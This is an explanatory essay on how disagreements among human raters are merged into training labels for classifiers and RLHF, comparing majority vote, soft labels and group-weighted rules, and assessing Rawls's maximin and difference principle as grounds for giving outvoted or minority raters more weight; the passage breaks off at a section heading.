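# Whose judgments count in human feedback data: majority voting, minority raters and Rawls's maximin principle

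## How raters' disagreements become a single training label

Developers of chatbots and content filters pay people, called raters, to judge text, and then train their systems on the judgments. Research papers also call raters annotators or labellers. A rater may decide whether an online comment is toxic, mark a chatbot's reply as harmful or safe, or pick the better of two replies to the same question. The judgment a rater records for one item is a label. Many raters are crowdworkers, who take on small tasks through online platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and some are specialists hired for their knowledge.

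Raters who judge the same item often disagree. Most training methods expect one answer per item, so someone has to choose a rule for combining the labels. For yes-or-no questions, the usual rule is majority vote, which gives the item the label most of its raters chose. Ratings on a scale are usually averaged. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, connect both practices to an assumption that each item has one true label, which raters approximate with some error. Under that assumption, extra raters cancel out one another's mistakes, and a rater whose labels are far from everyone else's is probably a bad one.

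The assumption suits some tasks, such as labelling photographs, where if nine people out of ten see a cat, the tenth probably clicked the wrong button. It suits questions of harm and offence much less, because people can read the same text with the same care and still judge it differently. Fleisig and colleagues review studies in which labels vary with raters' politics, race or membership of an affected community, though demographic traits predict disagreement on some tasks and hardly at all on others. The wording of the question also affects the labels. In one experiment they cite, raters were less willing to say that something broke a rule than to say that it had the features the rule forbids.

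### From labels to a trained model

The simplest system that learns from labels is a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, such as a filter that flags comments for a website to remove. During training, the classifier reads a comment and outputs the probability that it is toxic, such as 30%. The training procedure compares this probability with the comment's label (1 for toxic, 0 for not toxic) and adjusts the classifier slightly to move its output closer to the label. After enough adjustments, the classifier can sort comments that no rater has seen.

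Training a chatbot takes more steps, because it writes free text and no list of categories covers what it might write. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks into four steps. First, raters rank several of the model's outputs by some criterion, such as which is less harmful. If more than one rater has judged the same outputs, the developer then combines their rankings. Next, the developer uses the combined rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores how good any output is. Finally, the developer uses those scores to train the chatbot to produce high-scoring outputs more often. The reward model stands in for the raters and can score far more text than they could read. Some newer methods, of which Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the most common, skip the reward model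 and train the chatbot directly on the rankings, but they still need a rule for handling disagreement among raters.

Disagreement is often removed from the data before training starts. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, note that major public preference datasets either have a single rater per item, so no disagreement can appear, or merge several raters' choices into one label. They cite an analysis of two datasets with several raters per item, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which found disagreement in over 30% of the examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to plain error. HelpSteer2 was first released with only the raters' mean scores, and the individual labels were released later.

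Public information only partly shows how much of the judging people still do in 2026. Coyne describes RLHF as the dominant way of aligning language models after their initial training, and AI feedback as a major new trend. In AI feedback, a language model ranks the outputs instead of human raters. This is cheaper, and in early studies it did about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better. In one version, Constitutional AI, the ranking model applies a list of written principles.

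Anthropic relies on both written principles and paid raters. Its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the later stages of training aim to align the model's behaviour with the values in the company's published constitution. It also says that Anthropic uses workers, hired through data platforms, for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It doesn't say how much of the training signal comes from people, so the balance is unknown, and it may differ at other companies. According to an analysis that Xu and colleagues cite, major developers virtually stopped reporting on raters' backgrounds and training after 2022.

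Using written principles still leaves open whose judgment counts, because somebody has to write them, and the model that applies them learned what "harmful" means from text that people wrote. Coyne mentions a variant, Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative outside body, rather than the developer, chooses the principles, but its members can disagree just as raters do.

### Ten raters and one reply

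Suppose ten raters read the same chatbot reply and mark it "harmful" or "safe". Seven belong to group A and three to group B. All seven in group A mark it "safe", while in group B two mark it "harmful" and one marks it "safe".

Eight of the ten raters called the reply safe and two called it harmful, so majority vote labels it safe. If harmful counts as 1 and safe as 0, the training target is 0, the same as if all ten had called it safe. A soft label keeps the share of raters who chose each answer, so its target is 0.2.

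The penalty for errors in training affects what a classifier learns from each target. Let *q* be the probability of "harmful" that the classifier assigns to the reply. The standard penalty, cross-entropy, is −log(1 − *q*) when the target is 0, and it is lowest at *q* = 0. With the soft label of 0.2, the penalty is −0.2 log *q* − 0.8 log(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *q* = 0.2. If a developer instead trains on all ten labels separately, the total penalty is ten times this expression, so it is also lowest at *q* = 0.2.

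A different penalty can undo this. If training penalised the distance between *q* and each rater's label, the total over the ten raters would be 8*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 6*q*. That is lowest at *q* = 0, so the classifier would learn the majority's answer even though the two dissenting labels were in the data. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes both ways a classifier can come to reproduce the majority's opinion. Either the developer merges the labels by vote, or keeps them all and the errors are smallest when the classifier predicts the opinions of the largest group.

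Soft labels also have limits. A website has to remove a comment or leave it up, and a filter that removes anything above 0.5 will leave this reply up whether its label is 0.2 or 0. The developer could lower the threshold to 0.15, but then any two dissenters in ten would be enough to remove a reply, whoever they were. The label doesn't show who disagreed. In the example, two thirds of group B and nobody in group A find the reply harmful, but two dissenters in group A would have produced the same 0.2. Gordon and colleagues argue in the jury-learning paper that a designer who has to settle a dispute usually needs to know who disagrees and why. Their method lets the designer specify which groups' predicted judgments count, and in what proportion. Other rules give A and B equal weight despite their different sizes, or follow the maximin principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls and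 choose the option whose worst-off party does best.

The two raters who said "harmful" are outvoted raters on this item only. The third member of group B voted with the majority. The vote count doesn't show whether group B is a social minority, meaning a group that is small or disadvantaged in society at large. A conservative among liberal raters may be outvoted on most items while belonging to a group that is large in the country, and a member of a small ethnic group may agree with the majority nearly every time.

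The loss is slight for one reply, but it accumulates in one direction over a dataset. If raters split in this way on a thousand replies, majority vote produces a dataset with no harmful replies in it, although a fifth of the individual judgments were "harmful". Fleisig and colleagues point out that majority vote always discards the less popular ratings, not a random selection, and so can move the estimate away from the population's average opinion. They also cite evidence that merged labels agree disproportionately with white raters.

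RLHF has a similar problem. Suppose the ten raters compare the reply with a more cautious one, and eight prefer the original. A reward model usually treats the probability that a rater prefers reply *x* to reply *y* as σ(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)), where *r* is the score it gives and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the training data contain only the majority's choice, the fit keeps improving as the gap between the two scores widens. If they contain all ten choices, the fit is best when the gap is log(8/2), about 1.4, which makes σ equal 0.8. The original reply scores higher either way, so a chatbot trained to score well will lean towards it. But keeping all ten choices narrows the gap, which makes it easier for other considerations to outweigh. Xu and colleagues cite a finding that, with merged labels, the model gets as much reward for a decisive choice where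 raters split as for one where they agreed.

Whether the single label is a mistake depends on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. First, raters may extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide. OpenAI's researchers took this view of InstructGPT, their 2022 RLHF model, and wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. On this view, a split of eight to two is mostly noise and a single label is enough. Second, raters may supply evidence. If the evidence concerns a matter of fact, a vote is defensible, because a majority of independent and fairly reliable judges is more likely to be right than any one of them. If it concerns what a community thinks, the developer wants to know the split itself, which 0.2 records accurately. Third, raters may have some authority of their own as representatives of the public. Majority rule is then one of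 several possible ways to combine their judgments, and using it needs a moral defence.

A developer who chooses a rule for combining raters' judgments also chooses what role the raters play, even without considering the question. Coyne finds that published descriptions of RLHF often give only some of the reasons for such choices, or none.

### What majority labels did to toxicity scores

Developers also test models against majority labels, which can make a model look better than its users will find it. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measured this effect on a dataset from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, in which four to ten raters had judged each of 1.8 million online comments for toxicity. The best published classifier scored 0.95 on ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing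 would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1, so toxicity detection looked nearly solved.

Gordon and colleagues then estimated how often raters contradict themselves, corrected for it, and replaced the majority label in the test with individual raters' labels. A hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label correctly scored 0.73 on this test.

The well-known fall from 0.95 to 0.73 compares a real classifier's score against majority labels with the highest score possible for a classifier that always sides with the majority, when every rater counts. People sometimes mistake it for the decline of one classifier, though a real classifier of a popular design did fall by about as much, from 0.973 to 0.726. Careless raters do not explain the drop, because the 0.73 ceiling already corrects for raters who contradict themselves. Without that correction, the ceiling was 0.697. The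 size of the drop also depended on the task. A perfect majority-predictor had an accuracy of 99.7% at picking which sense of a word a sentence uses, but 62.6% at judging the credibility of articles.

On the toxicity data, the imaginary classifier had a recall of 0.494, so it caught only about half of the individual "toxic" judgments. The other half came from raters who were outvoted by a majority that found the comment acceptable. The classifiers of 2021 are long out of date, but a better model that still sides with the majority would have the same limit, because the limit comes from the labels.

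### Five rules compared

While Gordon and colleagues changed only the test, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, changed the training. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom read five replies to prompts about gender. The replies came from a small open model without safety filtering. Participants rated each reply for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt-reply pairs, with about 3.1 raters per pair.

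Raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases. Any difference counted as a disagreement, even "agree" versus "strongly agree", so the figure would be lower if raters could only have chosen "safe" or "harmful".

Some of the disagreement followed group lines. The percentages that Ali and colleagues report are differences in odds, after allowing for the rater's other characteristics:

- Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and 20.9% lower odds for stereotypical bias.
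- Conservatives had 27.9% higher odds than liberals of rating a reply as more sensitive, and 27% higher odds for emotional awareness. (The paper's abstract attaches the 27.9% to emotional awareness by mistake.)
- Black participants had 58% higher odds than White participants for sensitivity and 44% higher for emotional awareness.
- People aged 51 to 60 had 40.6% lower odds than those aged 18 to 30 of giving a higher helpfulness rating.

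If half of the women called a reply toxic, odds 18% lower for men would mean that 45% of them did, a gap of only five percentage points. Members of the same group also disagreed a good deal. Their agreement on toxicity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' replies. Training on one group's ratings at a time made a modest difference. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White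 participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'.

The rule for handling disagreement made a larger difference. The table lists the five rules that Ali and colleagues tried, how each would treat the reply in the ten-rater example, and how much each lowered the toxicity score compared with the same models before training.

| Rule | What the ten-rater reply contributes to training | Reduction in toxicity score |
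|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | Eight "safe" labels and two "harmful" | 0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | 0.2, which rounds to "safe" | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | One "safe" label | 0.158 |
| One rater at random | One label, with a 20% chance of "harmful" | 0.146 |
| Full consensus only | Nothing, since the raters disagreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority vote did. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for two-point ratings, although the two-point version also dropped the neutral answers. In joint training for toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, an alternative method, lowered it by only 0.020.

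Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is informative, that voting and consensus rules "suppress minority perspectives and weaken alignment", and that inclusive methods make models safer. Their experiment is decent evidence that discarding ratings makes this kind of training less effective, but much weaker evidence about minorities.

The researchers measured toxicity using GPT-4o-mini's scores, which they checked against two human experts on 50 replies, with 85% agreement. They did not measure whether the trained models matched outvoted raters' judgments any better, so a model could become less toxic by this measure without representing those raters better. In the group comparison, GPT-4o-mini gave higher marks for emotional awareness to the models trained on White and liberal participants' ratings. If higher marks meant better representation, then leaving out Black and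 conservative raters would represent people better.

It is also doubtful that social minorities supplied much of the lost signal on toxicity, the only quality the researchers used to compare the five rules. Only gender was associated with a significant difference in toxicity ratings, and half of the participants were women. Black and White participants' odds were almost identical, at a ratio of 1.015. Some groups, such as the 28 Hispanic participants, were too small for a difference to show, so there may still have been one.

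A shortage of training data, rather than the suppression of minority views, explains the poor result for full consensus. Raters gave identical ratings to only about 15% of the 1,761 pairs, which leaves roughly 260 to train on, and few methods would do well with so little data. By contrast, keeping all ratings supplies 5,475 toxicity labels, about three times as many as any rule that produces one label per pair.

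The number of labels cannot explain everything, because averaging also produces one label per pair and did nearly as well as keeping all the ratings. The small number of raters probably matters too. When two raters differ, or three choose three different points on the scale, there is no majority, and Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random. A good part of their majority-vote data may therefore be the opinion of one rater picked by chance, which would explain why majority vote beat the random-rater rule by so little. An average of three ratings is a steadier estimate than any one of them, even if every disagreement is a mistake. So the advantage of averaging over voting fits the old view of disagreement as noise about as well as it fits Ali and colleagues' view of it as information.

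An experiment could distinguish between the two views by giving each rule the same number of labels and having enough raters judge each reply to make a majority meaningful. It would then test how well each trained model predicts the outvoted raters' judgments of new replies.

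## Rawls's principle and what it would mean for raters

When ten raters have one vote each, a group with three members has less influence than a group with seven. Researchers who think the smaller group should have more influence often turn to John Rawls, an American political philosopher who asked how a society should distribute liberty, income and power. Rawls wrote about constitutions and economies, so anyone who applies his principle to labels has to make several decisions that he didn't.

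### Choosing rules without knowing one's place

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971 and later revised, Rawls (1999) imagines people meeting to choose the basic principles of their society. He calls this meeting the original position and the people in it the parties. They choose from behind a veil of ignorance, knowing general facts about economics and psychology but not their own class, talents, aims in life or attitude to risk. Since none of them can favour themselves, Rawls holds that whatever they would agree to is fair, even though nobody has ever made such an agreement.

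Rawls argues that the parties would first give everyone the same basic liberties. They would then allow inequalities in income, wealth and authority only if everyone had a fair chance at the better positions, and only if the inequalities brought the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. That last requirement, the difference principle, allows entrepreneurs better prospects than unskilled labourers if this encourages the entrepreneurs to do things that improve the labourers' prospects. The arrangement is unjust if treating entrepreneurs less generously would make the labourers better off.

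The maximin rule is a way for one person to choose between options with uncertain results. The person picks the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Rawls's example uses gains and losses in hundreds of dollars, and the chooser doesn't know which circumstances will occur.

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 |
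| 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

A maximin chooser takes decision 3. Someone who thought the three circumstances equally likely and chose the highest average would do the same, because decision 3 averages 6.3 and the others average 4.3 each. In another of Rawls's examples, the two rules lead to different choices. One option yields either 0 or *n*, and the other yields either 1/*n* or 1. If *n* is 1,000, a maximin chooser takes the second option, which yields either 0.001 or 1, because the first could yield nothing, even though it could also yield 1,000. Rawls agrees that this becomes irrational once *n* is large enough, and that the maximin rule is a poor guide to most choices under uncertainty.

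Many writers also call the difference principle "maximin", a name Rawls avoided in his book. He used it in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), an article for economists, but insisted that the difference principle, a standard of fairness, and the maximin rule for choice are "two very different things". In machine learning, maximin usually means minimizing the largest error that any group suffers. This uses the choice rule's method of calculation but gets its moral appeal from the difference principle, so an argument for either one may not support it.

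### Maximin, leximin and Rawls's own version

Suppose three people receive (2, 3, 4) under one arrangement and (1, 99, 99) under another. Maximin ranks (2, 3, 4) higher because its lowest number is higher. But it ranks (2, 4, 9) and (2, 3, 3) equally, because their lowest numbers are the same. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next-lowest numbers, and then the ones after that if necessary, so it ranks (2, 4, 9) higher.

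Philosophers usually read the difference principle as leximin, but Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, show from Rawls's text that he meant the least advantaged to be a group, in which gains to some members can outweigh losses to others. Suppose the group is everyone with less than 10, and each person's benefits count only up to 10. Then the distribution (1, 10, 10) totals 21 and beats (2, 9, 9), which totals 20, even though its worst-off individual has less. Maximin and leximin both rank (2, 9, 9) first.

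Tungodden and Vallentyne also prove that such trade-offs are hard to preserve. For example, if the group's boundary moves with the average, a few plausible conditions rule out ever preferring an arrangement that gives the worst-off person less. Trade-offs remain possible if the boundary depends only on how much the worst-off person has.

Rawls also stated a leximin form of the principle, for changes that help better-off people and make no difference to the worst-off. He expected to need it rarely, because in an economy a large gain for the better-off nearly always leaves some way to help the worse-off. With labels, such cases arise easily. Suppose half of group A calls a reply harmful and half calls it safe, while everyone in group B calls it harmful. If "harmful" counts as 1 and "safe" as 0, and *q* is again the probability of "harmful" that the model assigns, the average distance between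 *q* and the labels is 0.5 for group A, whatever *q* is, and 1 − *q* for group B. By maximin, every *q* from 0.5 to 1 is equally good, because nothing can improve group A's result. By leximin, the best *q* is 1, which agrees fully with group B without changing group A's result.

Rawls also limited where the difference principle applies. It is a standard for the basic structure of society, which an essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) lists as the constitution, an independent judiciary, legally recognised property, the economy and the family. He thought it was a mistake to demand that every transaction be just when considered alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, he also didn't want the principle in the constitution, and legislators would instead apply it when they organised property and the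 economy.

### Who the parties are and what they receive

For a labelling project, the parties could be the raters, the groups they belong to, or everyone the model affects. Raters are the easiest choice, since the developer already has their judgments. But Rawls's parties choose rules they will have to live under, and a rater may never use the chatbot or visit the website.

Franke (2021), in *Rawls's Original Position and Algorithmic Fairness*, identifies four complications in applying Rawls to algorithms. One is a boundary problem, the difficulty of deciding who has a stake. Franke's example is software that predicts which offenders will reoffend. It affects the people it classifies, but also the taxpayers who pay for needless imprisonment and the victims of crimes that a better prediction would have prevented. A comment filter likewise affects people who write comments, those the comments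 attack and those who only read them. Counting all of them would be closer to Rawls, but most have never labelled anything, so a developer would have to guess their judgments.

If the parties are groups, someone has to decide which groups. Rawls had a similar problem with occupations, because farmers divide into dairy farmers and wheat farmers, and so on without end. He concluded that a workable theory needs only a few social positions. Equal citizenship and level of income are the main ones, and sex, race and culture also matter when people's basic rights depend on them. The 1,095 people in Ali and colleagues' experiment could be grouped by gender, politics, ethnicity or age, and each division could give a different worst-off group.

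The goods need a counterpart too. Rawls distributes what he calls primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, which he assumes people want whatever else they want. What varies between raters is how well the model matches their judgments. That is closer to satisfaction than to a primary good, and Rawls deliberately refused to compare people's satisfactions. (A say in the decision would be closer to a political liberty, which he wanted everyone to have equally.)

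An early attempt to write Rawls's idea into an AI's objective measured how well off people are by their satisfaction. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) set the objective to the lowest utility that any human assigns to an outcome, and warned that such an AI would act only to help the least contented. People can be discontented for bad reasons. A rater who sees nothing wrong with racial abuse will disagree with many labels in a toxicity dataset, and may well be the worst-off rater if the measure is how closely the labels match each rater's judgments. By Rawls's measure, this rater may not be badly off, because wanting to allow more abuse does not deprive a person of rights or income. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, asks whether a hateful position should have equal influence on a model, and concludes that no way of weighting voices is neutral.

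The difference principle applies much more clearly to a crowdworker's pay than to their agreement with a classifier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the shares Rawls had in mind are what people receive for doing their part in productive work.

Finally, the developer has to identify the worst-off. Outvoted raters may not belong to a social minority, and neither group is necessarily among Rawls's least advantaged. Rawls defined the least advantaged mainly by income and suggested unskilled workers, or people with less than half the median, though he admitted that any boundary would be somewhat arbitrary. By that definition, a wealthy member of a religious minority is not among the least advantaged, while an unskilled worker from the majority religion is, and may never be outvoted on a label. Giving outvoted raters more weight therefore helps the least advantaged only on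 tasks where the least advantaged are outvoted, which a developer would have to check.

### Finishing the ten-rater example

In the earlier example, two of the three raters in group B called the reply harmful, and nobody in group A did. The target was therefore 0 by majority vote and 0.2 with a soft label.

With equal group weight, the developer works out the share of each group that said "harmful" and averages the two shares:

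(0 + 2/3) / 2 = 1/3

Each rater in group B then has 1/6 of the total weight and each rater in group A has 1/14, so one rater in B counts as much as two and a third raters in A.

For maximin, the developer also needs a measure of how badly the model serves each group. The simplest is absolute error, the distance between *q* and a rater's label. Everyone in group A chose 0, so A's average error is *q*. In group B, two raters are at a distance of 1 − *q* and one is at a distance of *q*, so B's average error is

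[2(1 − *q*) + *q*] / 3 = 2/3 − *q*/3

As *q* rises from 0, A's error grows and B's shrinks, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. Setting *q* = 2/3 − *q*/3 gives *q* = 1/2.

| Rule | Probability of "harmful" | Average error, group A | Average error, group B | Average error, all ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Soft label | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
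| Equal group weight | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Maximin over groups | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Compared with majority vote, maximin lowers group B's average error by 0.17 and raises group A's by 0.50. It brings the model closer to the two raters who said "harmful" and moves it away from the other eight, including the third member of group B. Rawls discussed a similar objection, that a billion dollars for the better-off could depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He answered that such lopsided choices don't arise in real societies, because equal liberty, fair opportunity and a competitive economy exclude them. Nothing comparable restricts the choices in a labelling project, and the choice in this example is fairly lopsided with only ten raters.

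Now suppose group A has a thousand members, all of whom say "safe". Its average error is still *q*, so maximin over groups still gives 1/2, and equal group weight still gives 1/3. The soft label falls to 2/1,003, or about 0.002. Both group rules preserve a small group's influence in a large pool because they ignore how many people are in the other group.

The result of equal group weight also depends on the penalty used in training. A classifier trained with cross-entropy learns 1/3. Minimising the average of the two groups' absolute errors, which is 1/3 + *q*/3, would instead give *q* = 0, the majority's answer. Maximin over groups gives 1/2 with either penalty.

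Group averages can also hide dissent within a group. If only one of group B's three members had said "harmful", B's average error would be 1/3 + *q*/3. Both groups' errors would then rise with *q*, so maximin would set *q* to 0. The dissenter would be outvoted within group B, and a rule meant to protect that group would not help this rater.

A developer could avoid this by applying maximin to single raters. Everyone who said "safe" has an error of *q*, everyone who said "harmful" has an error of 1 − *q*, and the larger error is smallest when *q* is 1/2. One dissenter among a thousand raters would therefore move the target from 0 to 1/2, even if that person clicked the wrong button. If the developer did this for every reply separately, all disputed replies would get the same target, whether the raters had split evenly or 999 to 1. The classifier would learn which replies raters disagreed about,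 but not which label most of them chose.

### Whether Rawls's conditions hold for raters

Rawls gives three features of a situation that make the maximin rule reasonable. The chooser has no reliable way to estimate probabilities and cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and the other options could lead to results the chooser can hardly accept. He argues that the original position has these features to a high degree. The parties have no idea how likely they are to be poor, his principles secure their liberties and a satisfactory standard of living, and under other principles they might end up in something like serfdom.

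A labelling project has few of these features. The developer can count the raters and knows that eight out of ten called the reply safe. Gains above the minimum also matter, since group A has no error under majority vote and an error of 0.50 under maximin. How grave the losses are depends on the task. Misjudging whether a chatbot's joke is funny does little harm. A filter that lets threats through can seriously harm the people who receive them, but those people may not include the raters who recognised the threats.

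Franke reaches a similar conclusion about algorithms in general. International conventions and national laws on AI resemble the original position in some ways, because their effects are major and hard to predict. Most design decisions are smaller, recur often and can be revised, and many of them call for a different attitude to risk. A system that recommends museums is more useful if it sometimes suggests one that the visitor may dislike. A motion detector that switches on the lights should be judged by its average performance. A developer can also revise a labelling rule and retrain the model. But while the model is in use, the rule can shift a very large number of decisions in the same direction, so the stakes are higher than for any single label.

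Franke also shows how choosing the wrong worst-off group can lead to a perverse result. In one example, an insurer owned by its customers uses software to approve claims. If the premium is 1 and the possible loss is 100, a customer whose valid claim the software rejects loses 101, compared with 100 without insurance. If this customer represents the least advantaged, the scheme fails the difference principle, even though customers generally prefer having it. Franke suggests leaving people whom the software misclassifies out of the comparison. The insurance scheme then no longer fails, but the same remedy would not help raters, because it would exclude the people whom the model gets wrong, and they are the reason for using maximin.

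Franke's last complication is that parties who know no probabilities can't discuss error rates, which are often the subject of debates about fair algorithms. One such debate is over how many valid claims the software may reject to catch one false claim. Franke considers a veil of uncertainty, which would let the parties know the probabilities but leave them unsure of their own place. They would then know how raters had split, so they would lack one of Rawls's reasons for using maximin.

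Rawls came to rely less on the maximin rule and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later denied that it alone could justify the difference principle. His main argument became reciprocity, the idea that better-off people should not gain at the expense of the worse-off. In an economy, reciprocity gives clear guidance up to a point, because some departures from equality make everyone richer. It gives no such guidance for the reply in the ten-rater example, because every change in *q* that brings the model closer to group B's judgments takes it further from group A's.

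### Harsanyi's case for the average

The economist John Harsanyi accepted the idea of an impartial choice but denied that it leads to the difference principle. In *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) argues that maximin leads to absurd decisions and that rational parties would maximise expected utility instead. Suppose a society has *n* people with levels of well-being *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, and a party assumes an equal chance of being any of them. The party's expected well-being is then the average, (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*. An impartial chooser would therefore pick the society with the highest average, even if its worst-off members did badly.

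Harsanyi's reasoning gives group B no extra weight when applied to the ten raters. A party with an equal chance of being any of the ten expects an absolute error of (2 + 6*q*)/10, which is lowest at *q* = 0, the majority's answer. With cross-entropy, the best answer is 0.2, the soft label. To give the groups equal weight, the party would have to imagine that a coin toss decides the group and a draw then decides the member. Someone with no stake in either group seems to have no reason to imagine that, unless there is already a reason to treat the groups as equals. Neuman argues more generally that ignorance of one's own identity does not by itself give priority to the worst-off.

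Rawls replied that the parties have no evidence for assuming equal chances and should not stake their whole lives on that assumption, particularly since they must be able to justify the choice to their descendants. He also objected that the average combines the satisfactions of people with different aims, as if the chooser had no aims of their own. Finally, he argued that people may be unable to promise honestly to follow a principle that requires some of them to accept worse lives so that others can prosper. He conceded that average utility and the difference principle would give similar results if the parties were very averse to risk.

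These replies are weaker when applied to labels. A developer has evidence about how opinion divides, at least among the raters, so it has some basis for estimating the chances. Few people would find it intolerable to be outvoted on one model response. A group that is outvoted on almost every response has a stronger complaint, and its position is closer to the one that worried Rawls.

Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, uses models of choice to argue that the parties in the original position would reject the difference principle even on Rawls's own assumptions. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, reply that he begs the question in favour of utilitarianism by using models that assume that what is rational for one person is also rational for a group. They add that the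 original position puts impartiality before rational self-interest and that, modelled correctly, it leads to the difference principle. Even if they are right, their defence depends on the special conditions of the original position, so it gives little support for using the principle where those conditions are missing.

### Fairness in one system and in society

Even if the difference principle is justified, we would still have to decide whether to apply it to individual decisions or to society as a whole. Franke (2024) argues in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle* that meeting the principle in each automated decision does not guarantee meeting it across society.

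The same problem can arise across two labels. Suppose a second reply goes to six raters from group A and three from group B. Four of the six in A call it harmful, and everyone else calls it safe. The groups' errors are now reversed, so B's average error is *q* and A's is 2/3 − *q*/3. A developer who applies maximin to each reply separately sets *q* to 1/2 both times, which gives each group an average error of 0.50 over the two replies. Under majority vote, both replies are labeled "safe". Each group then has an error of 0 on one reply and 0.67 on the other, for an average of 0.33, so both groups do better than they do under maximin applied to each reply separately.

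A developer can fix this by applying maximin to each group's average error over both replies, which here gives the same answer as majority vote. But the same problem then arises at a larger scale. A group that one company's filter serves badly may be served well by another company's, and both filters matter less to most people's prospects than wages, housing and schools.

*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a published response, uses examples and simulations to argue that applying the principle locally is not enough to make a society fair. It suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a basic income may reduce inequality more. That is plausible and closer to what Rawls had in mind, but a developer whose raters disagree about a label still has to choose a training target.

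### What people choose behind a veil

Researchers have also put people in situations that resemble the original position. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants. In one version, each participant played a game with three computer-controlled players, in which everyone gathered wood from their own field and some fields had more trees than others. The participant chose a principle for an AI assistant, which could either concentrate on the dense fields to produce the largest total harvest or help the players with the poorest fields.

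Some participants knew which field they would have, and others chose from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing. Those behind the veil more often told the assistant to help the worst-off, and they mentioned fairness more often when they gave their reasons. Neither politics nor attitude to risk adequately explained the difference in choices. Those who chose behind the veil were also more likely to keep to their choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them.

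Participants in that experiment had only two principles to choose from. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) asked groups of five students to agree on one of four principles for distributing income, before a random draw gave each student an income class and a matching payment. The principles were to raise the lowest income as far as possible, maximise the average, maximise the average with a guaranteed minimum, and maximise the average while limiting the gap between top and bottom. More than three quarters of the groups chose the average with a guaranteed minimum. Hardly any chose to raise the lowest income as far as possible, the option closest to the difference principle.

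The two results are compatible, since someone who wants a decent minimum and then a high average might well help the worst-off when the only alternative is to maximise the total. But both experiments involved things everyone wants more of, and neither tested what people would choose when the dispute is over whose judgment of a text should prevail.

The students' favourite principle resembles one that Rawls found harder to argue against than plain average utility. A natural version for raters minimises the average error, provided that no group's error exceeds a set limit. In the ten-rater example, a limit of 0.60 means that *q* must be at least 0.2. The average error rises with *q*, so the best choice is 0.2, the same as the soft label. A limit of 0.55 gives *q* = 0.35, and a limit of 0.50 gives *q* = 0.5, the same as maximin. No limit below 0.50 can be met, because lowering group B's error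 any further would push group A's error above 0.50.

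## Choosing raters so that minority views are collected

The rules for combining labels apply only to labels the developer has already collected. In the ten-rater example, the two "harmful" judgments can't influence the training target unless the developer asks those two raters. A developer who could afford only three labels for this reply and picked the raters at random would miss both dissenters 47% of the time, and all three raters would come from group A 29% of the time.

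The problem is worse for smaller groups. If a group makes up 10% of a large pool, three raters drawn at random will include none of its members 73% of the time, and even fifteen raters will include none 21% of the time. *NUTMEG* (2025) simulated minorities making up 10% to 50% of the pool, with 3 to 15 raters per item. Recovering a minority's opinions took more labels per item when the minority was smaller.

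A developer can buy more labels or choose raters more carefully. Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024) do the latter in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, citing Rawls as their reason. They argue that choosing raters at random mostly collects majority opinions, and that majority and minority opinions should be valued equally in tasks such as detecting hate speech.

### Active learning with a choice of rater

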